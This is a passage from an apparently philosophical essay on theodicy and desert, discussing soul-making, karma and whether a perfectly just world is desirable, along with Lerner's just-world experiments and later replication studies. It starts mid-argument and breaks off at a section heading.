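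Akiva doesn't deny that God may be punishing the poor, but he argues that a father who punishes his child still wants the child to eat. If God is like that father, he cares about more than what people deserve, and the stranger who helps Victor is doing what God wants even though she leaves Victor with less pain than he deserves. Lerner draws on Jewish tradition to defend a similar view, that relieving suffering can be morally valuable and spiritually beneficial even when the suffering is a just punishment from God.

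This is a good answer to the governor, but it gives up the idea that a perfectly just world would be the best one. A father who is glad when someone breaks his order would rather have his son fed than his order obeyed. People who think nobody deserves to suffer can avoid the conflict another way. By their standard Victor deserves at least zero, so helping him up from −10 brings him closer to what he deserves.

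### Pain as the price of other people's virtue

Akiva's first answer is more troubling, because it suggests that some people are poor so that others can earn salvation by helping them. Hick's view has a similar difficulty. He called the world a place of "soul-making", in which people grow into mature moral beings by dealing with their own hardship and helping others with theirs.

Campbell conceded that a person's own hardship does this only up to a point. He thought brief or moderate suffering can discipline and purify a character, but he found it offensive to say this about agony that is both intense and long. Slow torture can reduce even a heroic person to "one vast feeling-centre" for pain, no longer able to reason. Often the victim dies and cannot learn from it later. Campbell asked why God could not have given us bodies and minds incapable of such agony. We could still face danger, loss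 and a great deal of pain, so we could still be brave.

Hick also admitted that calamity sometimes produces resentment, selfishness and "disintegration of character", and concluded that soul-making must continue after death. Brian Earp, in *God and the Problem of Evil*, grants Hick's assumptions about souls but still finds they can't justify the kind or the amount of evil we see.

Later in the lecture, Campbell partly withdrew his concession. He noted that, other things being equal, we admire people more the more they suffer or expect to suffer for doing their duty. So it is hard to name a limit beyond which the possibility of further suffering would add nothing to the virtue people could achieve. He accepted this defense only tentatively, and it doesn't fit well with what he had said about torture. We may admire someone for risking torture, but once the pain has destroyed her ability to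 think, further pain gives her no more chance to be virtuous. The defense also doesn't apply to Campbell's own example of a toddler who plays too close to a fire and burns to death.

The toddler's death might still bring out great kindness in the neighbors. But this makes matters worse, because it treats the child's pain as a means to their improvement. If a court may not use people this way, as Kant insisted, it is hard to see why God may. *Evil and the Limits of Theology* recalls Ivan Karamazov, Dostoevsky's character who insists that no final harmony could justify the suffering and death of a single child. It also describes how the American philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams developed this kind of protest. She distinguished God's goodness to the world as a whole from his goodness to each person in it, and argued that it is not enough for good to outweigh evil across the whole world.

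Paytas tries to explain undeserved suffering using Kant's puppet show. He suggests that without natural disasters or diseases, many people might find God's existence so obvious that they never experienced a conflict between duty and self-interest. Illness and earthquakes may therefore help keep God hidden. Paytas designed this explanation partly for animals and for children who die too young to grow from their pain, because ordinary soul-making does not explain their suffering. He offers it only as a reason God might have. But it is open to the same complaint, because a fawn that dies in a forest fire suffers so that others can have morally useful doubts.

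Hemmingsen raises a more practical objection. If people need adversity to acquire the most valuable kind of virtue, then we should stop reducing disease and crime once only enough remains for that purpose. Hick could say that no society will ever remove all adversity, which is probably true. Hemmingsen answers that if a healthier society would offer as much chance to become virtuous, God should have started us in one.

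None of these objections restores the case for a world where only the wicked suffer. Someone can accept Campbell's point that virtue needs some undeserved risk and still think there should be far less undeserved suffering, and no torture or burned children. The best world might be much more just than ours without being perfectly just.

### Visible and hidden justice

In Kant's world, unlike ours, everyone knows that virtue is rewarded. The important feature of Campbell's world is that undeserved suffering never happens. We can separate the difficulties caused by people's knowledge from those caused by exact justice if we compare a world where everyone can see that justice is exact with one where it is equally exact but nobody knows. The last column describes a world where people often get more or less than they deserve.

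| | Exact and visible | Exact but hidden | Inexact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing right can *seem* to cost a person happiness overall | No | Yes | Yes |
| Doing right can *really* cost a person happiness overall | No | No | Yes |
| A sufferer can *seem* to be getting less than he deserves overall | No | Yes | Yes |
| Help can *really* leave someone happier overall, without improving his character | No | No | Yes |

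Kant's difficulty belongs to the first row. The man who faces the prince's gallows needs to think that he may lose everything by being honest, and Paytas says that an apparent conflict is enough. Most of Campbell's difficulty belongs there too, since we admire people for what they expect to suffer as well as what they do suffer. Hick's difficulty about compassion belongs to the third row. All these virtues could therefore survive in a perfectly just world, as long as nobody knew it was one.

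The second and fourth rows show what exactness removes even when it is hidden. The loss of real sacrifice seems minor. If a woman gives a kidney to a stranger and believes it will shorten her life, nobody who cares about her would be sorry to learn that God will make it up to her. The fourth row is more disturbing. If a doctor spent forty years treating sick children in a hidden just world, each of them would end up exactly as happy as they would have been without her. Her compassion would be real, and she might be the means by which they got what they deserved, but she would be wrong about why her work mattered. If she found out, she might well wish for a less just world in which she could make a difference.

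Exact justice would also be hard to hide. If good people were always healthy and bad people always ill, someone would notice. Justice would have to take a form that others can't see, such as peace of mind, or come later, in another life on earth, as in doctrines of karma, or after death. Campbell ended by relying on justice after death. He could find no plausible way to reconcile the worst suffering with a good God unless God compensates people for it in a future life, where they must still know themselves to be the same people who suffered. He first argued that a good world must contain undeserved suffering, and then hoped that God would cancel it out. These views are compatible because we don't know about the compensation when we risk our lives.

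Compensation can make up for a harm without making it right to have caused it. Suppose a hospital breaks a boy's leg so that its student nurses can practice being kind, and later pays him so generously that his life goes better than it would have. The boy may be satisfied, but the hospital has still wronged him. In *Evil and the Infinite Future Good*, Hick (1966) avoided the idea of a heaven that compensates people in proportion to their undeserved suffering. He hoped for a final state in which every life is perfected and all suffering has become part of a good that everyone shares. Since everyone there would be both good and happy, it resembles Kant's highest good more than a system of repayment. But it too leaves open whether anyone may break the boy's leg for the sake of such a good.

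Faith is also a problem for Kant, because he wanted people to believe in God's justice without knowing that it is real. Suppose a man would gain 100 units of happiness by giving false testimony to save his own life, but would lose 1,000 after death if God punishes him. If he thinks the chance of punishment is 5 percent, his expected loss is 50 units, so honesty still looks like a sacrifice. At 20 percent, the expected loss is 200, and honesty becomes the prudent choice. Strong faith could therefore have the effect Kant feared from knowledge. Kant could answer that hardly anyone calculates like this when facing the gallows, and that a distant, uncertain punishment frightens people less than one they can practically see. Paytas accepts that someone whose faith never wavered might be unable to develop virtue, but he thinks few people go through life without doubts, because they see so much undeserved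 suffering.

Job's friends believed that God's justice was plain to see, so when they found him covered in sores, they told him that he must have sinned. Job insisted that he had not. The Immanent Frame's *Defining “theodicy” (Part II)* explains that Kant admired Job for this, and valued his honesty about his doubts above any insight into God's plans. Hare (2026), in *On Artistic and Moral Wisdom in the Theodicy*, describes Kant's position as faith in a wisdom behind the universe that is hidden from us.

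At the end of the story, God rebukes the friends and gives Job twice as many animals as before, along with ten more children. Job had not known this would happen, so the reward does not spoil his answer to Satan. But his first ten children are still dead, and the story never suggests that they deserved it.

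## Karma: a just world with no judge

A believer in karma could say that Job was right to insist he was innocent in this life, and that his friends were right that he had sinned, but in an earlier one. In the Gospel of John, Jesus's disciples ask whether a man blind from birth had sinned or his parents had, and Jesus says neither. *Karma, Rebirth, and the Problem of Evil* (Whitley Kaufman, 2005) quotes the scholar Ananda Coomaraswamy, who answered the disciples' question on behalf of Indian thought with "this man", meaning that the man had sinned in a previous life.

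*Karma* comes from a Sanskrit verb meaning "to do". *Karma, Morality, and Evil* (Burley, 2014) explains that in the doctrine it means an action that we can judge morally, together with the action's power to affect the doer's life, perhaps after rebirth. This differs from ordinary cause and effect because the results return to the doer and fit the action. *Can sense be made of the Buddhist theory of karma?* (Hayes, 1989) describes the popular Buddhist view of karma as a principle of nature by which virtue leads to joy and vice to sorrow.

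In its universal form, karma is the most complete doctrine of a just world without a judge. It holds that every pleasure and pain is deserved, but this life doesn't have to look fair because people get what they deserve over many lives. The German sociologist Max Weber thought there had never been a more consistent explanation of evil.

Many believers give karma a more limited role. Some Buddhists deny that all pain comes from past deeds, and *Theodicy is not the core of karma* disputes the assumption that traditional Buddhists developed the doctrine to explain why bad things happen to good people. In the Hindu and Buddhist traditions, Burley explains, good actions can improve a person's prospects, but the longer-term aim is to escape the cycle of rebirth altogether. So even people who are certain that everyone gets what they deserve may hope to be released from that world.

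### What the process would have to do

Suppose Victor beats a stranger for his money and dies rich at ninety. In a later life, a grizzly bear mauls him. If the mauling is justice and nobody arranged it, an impersonal process must have done several difficult things.

Karma must first register what Victor did. According to *When does karma stop being karma* (2020), Jains held that karmic results follow from the act itself, whatever the person's state of mind, while the early Buddhist texts identified karma with intention. If intention matters, the process has to distinguish Victor from a surgeon who causes as much pain.

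Karma must then convert a beating into an amount of mauling, perhaps after allowing for the years Victor spent nursing his mother. The ancient Hindu law code of Manu lists some conversions, such as rebirth as a rat for stealing grain and as a tiger for stealing a horse. But the list doesn't explain why a rat's life is the right amount of suffering for stolen grain.

Finally, the process must bring Victor and the bear together. If a robber is to hurt him instead, the result depends on the robber's choice, and if the robber decides against it, something else will have to hurt Victor.

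The American philosopher Bruce Reichenbach examines these difficulties in *Karma, causation, and divine intervention* (1989). A chain of ordinary causes in the outside world might connect the beating to the bear. Reichenbach grants that this is logically possible but finds it unbelievable, because over many lifetimes the chain would have to reach the right person and hurt him to the right degree.

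In most of the traditions he discusses, the person carries the effects instead. The Hindu Mimamsa school held that actions leave unseen potencies in the self until they bear fruit. Jains described a fine, invisible matter that sticks to the soul because of passions such as anger and greed. Buddhists, who deny a permanent self, often spoke of seeds carried in the series of mental and physical events that make up a person.

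Some of this is quite believable if the results are psychological. Keown argues in *Karma, Character, and Consequentialism* that Buddhist karma is fundamentally about how actions change the person who performs them. A man who often gives in to rage becomes easier to enrage, loses his friends and ends up miserable without any judge sentencing him. Reichenbach points out that even here we have no scale for checking that the misery matches the wrong. Changes in Victor's character also don't explain the bear, let alone earthquakes and plagues.

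The Vaisheshika school answered that each self is eternal and present everywhere, so its merit and demerit can act on distant things. Uddyotakara, a philosopher of the related Nyaya school, gave the example of someone watering a tree. Whether the tree flourishes may depend on the karma of the person who will later eat its fruit. Reichenbach objects that if selves are everywhere and have no other essential qualities, it is hard to see how there could be more than one.

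Vaisheshikas used the same unseen quality to explain how magnets move things. We could therefore think of karma as a force that nobody has explained yet, and the lack of an explanation doesn't prove that it is unreal. But karma would have to respond to guilt, while a magnet only has to respond to iron, and calling karma a law of nature doesn't explain how it could do so.

### Bringing back the judge

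Buddhists, Jains and some Hindu schools believe karma works without a god to administer it. Nyaya philosophers disagreed, arguing that an unconscious law needs a conscious God to apply it, just as an axe needs someone to swing it. The Hindu philosopher Shankara likewise held that actions and unseen qualities could not deliver the right results by themselves.

A God who knows everything could weigh intentions and compare unlike acts. Barua (2022), in *The Mystery of God and the Claim of Reason*, notes that some theologians think only such a God or an enlightened sage could trace how present suffering corresponds to past evil. But Reichenbach presents a dilemma about whether a God who administers karma is free to forgive. If God must apply the law exactly, he cannot show mercy, and there is little point in praying for help. If he may depart from it, some people will suffer less than they deserve,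 and we will want to know why he doesn't spare more people.

Some Hindu thinkers reply that God's grace is like sunlight, which falls on all plants but helps only those that are ready for it. This avoids favoritism, though Reichenbach thinks it leaves God as little more than a background condition. A believer who wants a more personal God has to accept that generosity like that of the landowner in the vineyard means people won't always get exactly what they deserve.

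### Would karma be fair if it were real?

Kaufman asks whether karma could justify the suffering we see, leaving aside how it works. He chooses to examine a simplified version in which all suffering is deserved. Monima Chadha and Nick Trakakis answered him point by point in a 2007 article, which also appeared in Portuguese as *O Carma e o Problema do Mal* (2021). They object that he ignores the scriptures and treats a deliberately sketchy doctrine as a complete theory.

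Kaufman's first objection concerns memory. If he got cancer, he would have to suppose that he was being punished but have no idea whether he had done the wrong last week or countless lives ago. He thinks that justice requires telling people what they are being punished for, and that they can't learn from a punishment they don't understand.

Chadha and Trakakis reply with the example of a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian, hits a pole and wakes from a coma a month later, remembering nothing. A reasonable court would still expect him to acknowledge what he did. They add that people can learn that murder is wrong without committing it. These are fair points, but the court can show the driver his wrecked car and the results of a blood test, while the cancer patient learns only that he must have done something. Kaufman (2007), replying to them under the same title as his first article, says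 there is no correlation at all, not even an imprecise one.

The memory objection is a stronger argument against the view that karma teaches people than against the view that it gives them what they deserve. If the last murderer on Kant's island lost his memory, a retributivist could still think he deserved to suffer.

Kaufman's second objection is that the suffering is out of proportion. He finds it hard to believe that people who starve with their families, or who died at Auschwitz, had done something in a past life terrible enough to deserve it. Chadha and Trakakis answer that the cruelty of people like Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot is just as hard to comprehend, but it happened. Kaufman replies that it is implausible that so many people were once that evil. He also asks whether the Africans whom traders enslaved had been so much worse in their past lives than everyone else.

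A defender of karma could point out that there needn't be as many tyrants as victims, since someone who tortured a thousand people could be tortured in a thousand later lives. This might account for the suffering caused by torture, but cancer and Parkinson's disease add a great deal that no human being ever inflicted on another. Punishing the old torturers would also require new ones, who would then have to suffer in turn.

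Chadha and Trakakis deny that people can get rid of bad karma only by suffering for it. They borrow a comparison with an archer. Karma now taking effect is like an arrow the archer has already shot and can't call back. Stored karma is like the arrows in his quiver, and the karma of future acts is like the arrow he is about to shoot, all of which he still controls. Meditation, devotion or selfless action can make stored karma harmless, which offers a way out of the cycle. But if a torturer can escape suffering by meditating, the world is exactly just only if meditation also changes what he deserves.

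Kaufman also asks how the process began. If each life's misfortunes result from wrongs in the life before, we never reach a first wrong, and he compares this to borrowing money to pay off a debt. Chadha and Trakakis reply that a free choice can explain why someone deserves to suffer, so we need not trace the causes back forever. Kaufman accepts that this stops the regress, but says karma then explains suffering no better than the Christian story of the Fall does.

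Galen Strawson's argument makes the issue harder for both sides. He held that to be responsible for their own character, people would have to complete an endless series of choices, which nobody could do. People who have lived infinitely many lives have at least had time for such a series, but in every life they chose with a character they already had.

Death is another difficulty, because even the most virtuous people die. Chadha and Trakakis say that Hindus and Buddhists generally don't regard death as a great evil. The *Bhagavad Gita*, a Hindu scripture, compares death to changing out of worn clothes. Kaufman replies by asking why killing would then be wrong.

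His last objection is that nothing could count as evidence against karma. The doctrine holds that whoever suffers must have done wrong, and if we can't find the wrong, it must have happened in another life. By his account, Chadha and Trakakis reply that we could verify the doctrine after death, which he finds unhelpful to anyone still alive. He thinks this matters morally because people have used karma to defend the Indian caste system. Karma may need no judge, but anyone who says a poor man's poverty is his own fault is judging him without evidence of what he did.

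### Could anyone be wronged?

Kaufman's most important objection concerns free will. He imagines a terrorist deciding whether to bomb a civilian area. If karma determines what happens, the terrorist is like an executioner who gives a lethal injection. If he is free to kill people who don't deserve it, some suffering is undeserved.

Chadha and Trakakis think there is a third possibility, in which the terrorist chooses freely but his victims deserve to die anyway. Suppose he is choosing between two cafés. If the customers in both deserve to die that day, he can choose either one, but those he spares will have to die some other way. If only the customers in the first café deserve it, he can't be free to bomb the second with its customers inside. Kaufman calls this an oddly constricted kind of freedom, since people could punish the guilty without permission but could never harm the innocent.

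The third possibility also leads to a more general problem. Suppose that Victor breaks Ann's arm in a world where every harm is deserved. The problem can be set out as follows:

1. Every harm that anyone suffers is a harm that he or she deserves.
2. So Ann deserved to have her arm broken.
3. Giving people a harm they deserve is doing justice to them, and does not wrong them.
4. So Victor did not wrong Ann. The same is true of every attacker and every victim, so nobody is ever wronged.
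5. Ann must have deserved the broken arm because of something bad she did earlier, such as breaking someone else's arm.
6. But by step 4, she didn't wrong that person either.
7. If people deserve to suffer only for wronging others, it follows that nobody deserves to suffer.
8. Ann's broken arm was therefore undeserved, which contradicts step 2.

If the argument works, a world where every harm is deserved can't contain any harm. Step 7 is the easiest to deny, because people might deserve to suffer for their intentions. Victor meant to hurt Ann and didn't care whether she deserved it, which is bad even if she did deserve it. This reply fits the Buddhist emphasis on intention, but it makes every crime resemble a failed attempt, since the criminal tries to wrong someone and never succeeds. And an attacker who believed in karma might sincerely think he was giving his victim what she deserved.

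The American philosopher Paul Edwards drew the related conclusion that belief in karma gives no guidance about what to do. Burley illustrates this with Arjuna, the warrior in the *Bhagavad Gita* who hesitates to fight his own relatives. If karma is just, then any relatives Arjuna kills deserved to die, and if he puts down his weapons and they kill him, he deserved it. Arjuna might still want to avoid bad karma for himself, but he can't do so by making sure that others are treated justly, because they will be treated justly whatever he does.

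#### The wrong executioner

Chadha and Trakakis reject step 3. They argue that a guard leading a condemned serial killer to the execution chamber may not shoot him, even though he is about to die for his crimes. In the same way, it isn't the terrorist's role to punish people, even if they deserve it. If he leaves them alone, their karma will take effect in some other way.

This is a good reply to the claim that whoever delivers a deserved harm acts rightly. Most of us think the guard would do wrong, and perhaps that he would wrong the prisoner. But we forbid people to take the law into their own hands largely because they might punish an innocent person or punish too harshly. In a world where every harm is exactly deserved, neither could happen.

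The reply also changes what makes murder wrong. Kaufman says that, on this view, everyone who died in the attacks of September 11, 2001 deserved to die, and the only thing wrong with the attacks was that the wrong people carried them out. Defenders can add that the hijackers acted from hatred, but they have given up the most obvious complaint, that the victims had done nothing to deserve it.

Giving this up makes the problem of proportion worse. Shooting a condemned man a few minutes early is much less serious than murdering an innocent child. If every murder is more like shooting the condemned man, no murder is bad enough to justify the worst suffering that karma is supposed to explain.

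#### Making it up to the victim

The other reply is to reject step 1. Perhaps Ann didn't deserve the broken arm, but she will receive something good later to make up for it. Suppose she deserves 20 units of welfare over all her lives and the injury reduces her welfare by 8. If she later gets 8 units that she wouldn't otherwise have had, she still ends up with 20. Victor still wronged her, so he can deserve to suffer for it, and the contradiction disappears.

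This world can still be perfectly just in terms of total welfare. But Ann also deserved not to be attacked, and no later happiness can give her that. Under this reply, then, happiness can match virtue even though people don't get everything they deserve.

It also gives up the explanation that made karma attractive. Kaufman cites the philosopher Arthur Herman, who called this a theory of recompense, not karma. Coomaraswamy could no longer be sure that the blind man had sinned, because the man might instead be owed compensation for his blindness. Sufferers would lose the assurance that their pain has a reason, but others could no longer accuse them of having earned it.

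On a narrower version, karma explains only natural evils, such as diseases and earthquakes, and not the harms people do to one another. Kaufman objects that many harms have both natural and human causes, as when an earthquake destroys a badly constructed building. Chadha and Trakakis answer that a distinction can be real even when it is hard to apply. That seems right, but this version too allows a great deal of undeserved suffering.

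### The burned child

In *Theism and the Problem of Evil*, Campbell attacks the idea that all suffering is punishment. He targets the Christian doctrine that everyone is wicked, which he thinks small children refute because they can feel pain before they are old enough to sin. He gives the example of a toddler who burns to death. He refuses to believe that the child is being justly punished, and says that anyone who can believe it "ought to have his heart as well as his head examined".

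Believers in karma can answer the argument, though not the charge that their view is insulting. They agree that the toddler has done nothing wrong in this life, but say that she did in an earlier one. On this view, the child suffers for what she did herself, which gives karma an advantage over the doctrine of inherited guilt. Campbell rejects that doctrine too. He argues that a person can't be guilty of an act unless he at least helped to bring it about, so nobody can share in Adam's guilt merely by being human.

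Whether she did it depends on what would make her the same person as the wrongdoer. She has a different body and no memory of the crime, and she is too young to have the character that led to it. Many Hindus identify a person with the soul, so they can say that the same soul that committed the crime now suffers. Buddhists can't say this. In the *Milindapanha*, a Buddhist dialogue that Chadha and Trakakis quote, the sage Nagasena compares a person's existence over time to milk that turns into curds and then butter. The butter comes from the milk but isn't the same thing. If the child comes from the wrongdoer in that way, we can understand why she might inherit the effects of his crime, but it is much harder to see why she would deserve them.

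## Lerner's shock experiment: what people do when they assume the world is just

People who have never heard of karma also sometimes assume that those who suffer must have deserved it. *Who Believes in a Just World?* (Rubin and Peplau, 1975) quotes the sociologist Erving Goffman's observation that people often see a physical disability as just retribution for something the disabled person, his parents or his tribe did. Jesus's disciples made the same assumption when they asked whose sin had caused a man's blindness.

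In *Observer's Reaction to the "Innocent Victim"* (1966), Melvin Lerner and Carolyn Simmons tried to find out when people react like this and when they feel compassion instead. They also wanted to know how societies that produce cruelty keep the support of ordinary people who have harmed no one.

### Watching someone suffer

Seventy-five women from an introductory psychology course took part, in groups of four to ten. Lerner and Simmons left out three who had learned the real purpose in advance. They chose women partly because they expected women to show more compassion than men, which would make any rejection of the victim more striking.

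The students thought they would practice recognizing emotional states. In the waiting room they met another young woman, who was supposedly there for a learning experiment but secretly worked for the researchers. They then watched her on a television monitor for ten minutes as she tried to learn pairs of nonsense syllables. She seemed to receive severe electric shocks for her mistakes and cried out in pain, but she was acting and the broadcast was a recording. Anyone would make mistakes on such a task, so the students had little reason to blame her for the shocks.

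The groups differed in what they believed about her situation. Some students had voted by secret ballot on what should happen to her in a second session, and all but two chose to have her earn money for correct answers. In another group, she at first refused to take part, but gave in when the researcher told her that the observers would otherwise lose their course credit.

Afterward, each student rated the victim on 15 scales, such as likable to unlikable. Lerner and Simmons subtracted the rating the student had earlier given herself, so a negative score means the student thought less of the victim than of herself.

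| What the observers believed | Number of observers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Their vote had succeeded, and she would now earn money | 14 | −5 |
| The shocks happened in the past, and she was now well and had received some money | 10 | −11 |
| The experiment was over | 14 | −13 |
| They had voted, but did not know the result | 11 | −25 |
| A second session of shocks was coming | 14 | −26 |
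| She had agreed to suffer for the observers' sake | 9 | −34 |

The students who expected more shocks rated the victim about 21 points lower than those who had secured her a reward, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Those who thought the experiment was over gave ratings in between and did not differ reliably from either group. So the results do not clearly show that people think worse of a victim merely because her suffering will continue. The low score of the woman who suffered for others is also uncertain, because it comes from only nine observers and was not confirmed by a second measure, based on questions such as how easily she would win people's affection.

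### A need to believe in justice

Lerner's explanation is that people need to believe that what happens to them fits what they do. Without that belief, they could not trust that studying hard or driving carefully would do them any good. The belief seems objective only if it holds for everyone, so an innocent person's suffering threatens it.

According to Santa Clara University's *The Just World Theory*, people who meet such a threat either help the victim or persuade themselves that no injustice has occurred, for example by deciding that a homeless man is lazy. Lerner (1980) thought that observers who cannot find fault with anything a victim did may have to find fault with his character, which psychologists call *derogating* the victim. The theory explains why voting to help wasn't enough, because until the students heard the result, the woman might still face more undeserved pain. It also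 predicts the harsh view of the woman who suffered for others, since a generous person's pain is especially hard to reconcile with a just world.

Guilt could explain some of the same results. Earlier experiments had found that people who harm someone often devalue their victim, and the students in the last row of the table got course credit through the victim's pain. The other students had done nothing to put her in that position, though they did sit and watch. Lerner and his colleagues later reported that even observers with no part in the procedure devalued the victim, which suggests guilt is not the whole explanation.

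The experimenter's behavior may also have influenced the students. When a psychologist calmly plans another round of shocks, observers have some reason to think that nothing is wrong. In written comments, 40 students were mostly positive about the experiment and 25 mostly negative. Those who approved of it gave the victim an average score of −24, and those who condemned it gave −5. This could mean that people who trust the experimenter think less of the victim, although Lerner and Simmons took it to show that observers must reject either the situation or the person. But the experimenter's behavior doesn't easily explain the gap between the two groups that voted, because the experimenter had given both the same choice.

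Other explanations attribute derogation to the observer's own distress. *Rejection of Victims* (Deutsch, 1976) examined the theory that observers derogate a victim to avoid the upsetting thought that they could become victims too. *New study suggests 5 decades worth of psychology research on victim derogation was flawed* (Dolan, 2020) reports evidence that negative emotions, and people's attempts to avoid them, play an important role. These accounts are hard to separate from Lerner's, because the thought that innocent people suffer is upsetting largely for the reason he gives.

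Another difficulty for his theory is that helping a victim and derogating her are not simple substitutes. In *Justification and Compensation* (1976), people who could help the victim first derogated her less, as Lerner would expect. But people who derogated her first were no less helpful afterward. It is hard to see why they would still want to help her if they had really convinced themselves that she deserved to suffer.

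### Does the effect replicate?

*Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* (Dawtry, Callan and colleagues, 2020) combined 55 experiments from 1966 to 2016, with 5,947 participants. On average, people rated a victim 0.15 standard deviations lower when her fate was more unjust. This difference is very small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the greater injustice would give the lower rating only about 54 percent of the time. In the 1966 experiment, the ratings of students who expected the victim to get more shocks and those who had secured her a reward differed by about 1.1 standard deviations.

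The average combines methods that produced very different results. People derogated the victim in all eight experiments where they watched someone in pain over what looked like a camera feed, by between 0.53 and 1.69 standard deviations. Most later researchers had people read a short description instead, and some found derogation while others found the opposite. The older experiments tended to be more vivid, so the effect may have shrunk because the methods changed, or because people have become less willing to speak badly of victims.

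The estimate also depends on which results went unpublished. If researchers held back a moderate share of the experiments that found no derogation, the true average would be about 0.04, which is practically nothing. Dawtry and colleagues think it more likely that clear results in either direction were easier to publish, which would put the average between 0.11 and 0.13.

They ran two new experiments to separate vividness from age. In one, 561 people either watched security footage of a real robbery or assault or read an accurate description of it. Viewers rated the victim lower than readers did when comparing the victim with themselves, but not when rating the victim without a comparison. In the other, 801 people watched or read about a man whom a mugger dragged along the ground and kicked in the face. Half of them learned that he was a drug dealer. On an 11-point scale where 6 means "as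 good a person as I am" and higher numbers are worse, the innocent man's score was 6.1 among readers and 6.8 among viewers. The drug dealer's was 8.6 among readers and 8.4 among viewers, a difference too small to be reliable. So vividness made people think worse of the victim only if he was innocent, as Lerner's theory predicts.

Other attempts have failed. *Do Injustice and Mortality Salience Impact Secondary Victimization* (2023) describes three experiments in which exposure to injustice had no substantial effect on how much people blamed or derogated victims. People may also have gentler ways of protecting their belief in a just world. *Social Distancing From Innocent Victims by Spatial Distality* (Dawtry, Callan and colleagues, 2026) reports twelve studies in which people placed the word "You" on a screen near to or far from other people's names, or did similar tasks. They placed themselves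 farther from people who had suffered unjustly, and this did not depend on blaming or derogating them. Lerner had similarly suggested that people divide the world in two and accept that injustice happens in the part where they don't live.

It seems safest to conclude that people sometimes think less of innocent victims, especially when they watch them suffer, but that this reaction is far from universal.

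### Punishment for the past or compensation in the future

People who believe in a just world may see a misfortune as the result of past wrongdoing, which psychologists call belief in *immanent justice*, or expect good fortune to make up for it eventually, which they call belief in *ultimate justice*. In *Maternal belief in a just world and moral commentary*, Kishimoto and Kurihara (2026) measured the first with statements such as "Those who plot evil will be brought down by their own schemes" and the second with statements such as "The day will come when all victims who have suffered will be rewarded".

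If Ann breaks her arm, someone who believes in immanent justice must suppose she did something wrong. Someone who believes in ultimate justice can accept that she is innocent, though he may see less need to help her if he is sure she will be all right in the end. Defenders of karma must also say whether a sufferer is being punished for past wrongs or is owed something.

Kishimoto and Kurihara describe an experiment in which adults and children aged five to nine heard about someone who had been lucky or unlucky. Even five-year-olds tended to assume that a lucky person had done something good the day before. From about age seven, children increasingly assumed that an unlucky person had done something bad. Participants of all ages expected good things to happen the next day to both the lucky and the unlucky person. That looks more like general optimism than a belief that people are compensated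 for bad luck.

Kishimoto and Kurihara watched 24 Japanese mothers read their children a picture book about a hero who defeats a villain. Mothers with a stronger belief in ultimate justice added more remarks about good and evil to the story. They may be passing on the belief this way, but a correlation in such a small group cannot show that they are.

### What goes with the belief

Rubin and Peplau developed a questionnaire that measures how strongly people believe in a just world, and many researchers have since studied what correlates with high scores. Newer scales separate a respondent's *general* belief that people get what they deserve from their *personal* belief that the world treats them fairly.

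Silva, Pedrero and colleagues (2024), in *Just-World Beliefs, System Justification, and Their Relationship with People's Health-Related Well-Being*, reviewed 26 articles, 16 on just-world beliefs and the rest on a related tendency to defend the existing social order. People with stronger just-world beliefs reported greater well-being in groups as different as Chinese adolescents, Australian women in prison and patients with chronic lung disease. The personal belief was usually more closely linked to well-being than the general belief. Among Thai students, for example, the personal belief was associated with fewer symptoms of depression, while the general belief had no significant association with them.

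Silva and colleagues suggest that the belief helps people by giving them a sense of control. But 22 of the 26 articles measured belief and well-being at only a single point in time. Well-being could instead strengthen the belief, because people whose lives go well have more reason to think that the world treats them fairly.

The evidence that people who believe in a just world blame victims more is also partly correlational. Twardawski, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Role of just-world beliefs, victim identifiability*, found this link in two experiments, with 363 and 1,143 people. They varied what people knew about the victim and whether an offender was prominent, but they measured the belief without varying it. The first experiment suggested that the link depended on these details, but the larger one did not confirm that dependence.

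*Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?* (Conway, Dawtry and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies with 1,116 people, in which the difference between measuring a belief and changing something in an experiment is especially clear. In one dilemma, a firefighter can save five people in a burning building only by trapping a sixth, who will die. Some participants read that the sixth person had started the fire for fun. Each dilemma also had a version in which the five risked only injury, so the researchers could separate people's reluctance to do harm from their concern for the size of the benefit.

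Participants were more reluctant to sacrifice an innocent person than a guilty one, while their concern for the benefit did not differ reliably. Conway and colleagues varied the person's guilt experimentally, so they can say that it caused the difference. They had considered that people might sacrifice an innocent victim more readily because they distance themselves from someone who threatens their belief in justice, but the results went against this.

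However, the researchers only measured just-world beliefs. People with stronger beliefs were less concerned about the benefit and somewhat less reluctant to do harm. Both links disappeared once the researchers accounted for psychopathy, a trait that includes callousness toward others, so the belief itself may have had nothing to do with these choices.

The largest of these studies is also correlational. In *Is It a Just World After All?*, Li, Guo and Luo (2025) analyzed survey answers from 81,543 people in 57 societies, collected between 2010 and 2014. Older people believed more strongly in a just world, but people about 16 years older scored only 0.075 points higher on a ten-point scale. A comparable difference in relative income within a society went with a difference of 0.24 points. The link with age was stronger in societies that value adapting to circumstances. Li and colleagues suggest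 that older people need the belief more as they lose control over their lives, but people born earlier might have believed this strongly all along.

Their measure was a single question about whether most people would try to be fair or would take advantage of you if they got the chance. This is closer to a measure of trust than of the belief that people get what they deserve. Someone could think nearly everyone is fair and still be certain children who get cancer have done nothing to deserve it.

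### Judging in the wrong order

To judge fairly whether someone is getting what she deserves, we have to find out what she did or what she is like, decide what she deserves on that basis, and only then compare it with what she is getting. Many of Lerner's observers seem to have started with what was happening to the victim and adjusted their opinion of her to fit.

The clearest evidence for this comes from the two groups that saw the same recording and voted on what should happen next. One group then learned that she would get the money. They had learned only how the vote had gone and nothing about her character, yet they rated her 20 points higher than the other group did.

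People who reason this way draw a valid conclusion from a mistaken assumption, that everyone gets what they deserve. If that were true, and this woman is getting shocks, she would deserve them. An outcome can be evidence of what someone deserves when we know how the two are connected. A high grade from a careful teacher, for example, is a good sign that a student did excellent work. But Lerner had found in an earlier experiment that when chance rewarded one of two workers, observers persuaded themselves that the lucky one had performed better.

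Nadia, who cut her hand in the furniture workshop, could lose the $500 she deserves in compensation if her colleagues reason this way. They might hear about the injury and conclude that she had been careless, although the workshop had failed to repair the saw. They would then see no reason to give her the money.

Judging people's character by how well they do can also make any world look just. Suppose an observer of Ross's mismatched world thinks less of Ann because she is miserable and more of Victor because he is happy. If the observer adjusts his opinions far enough, he will believe he is looking at the matched world. The impression that good people generally do well is therefore weak evidence that they do, since some of us may have decided who is good by looking at who does well.

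### A comforting belief is not a good world

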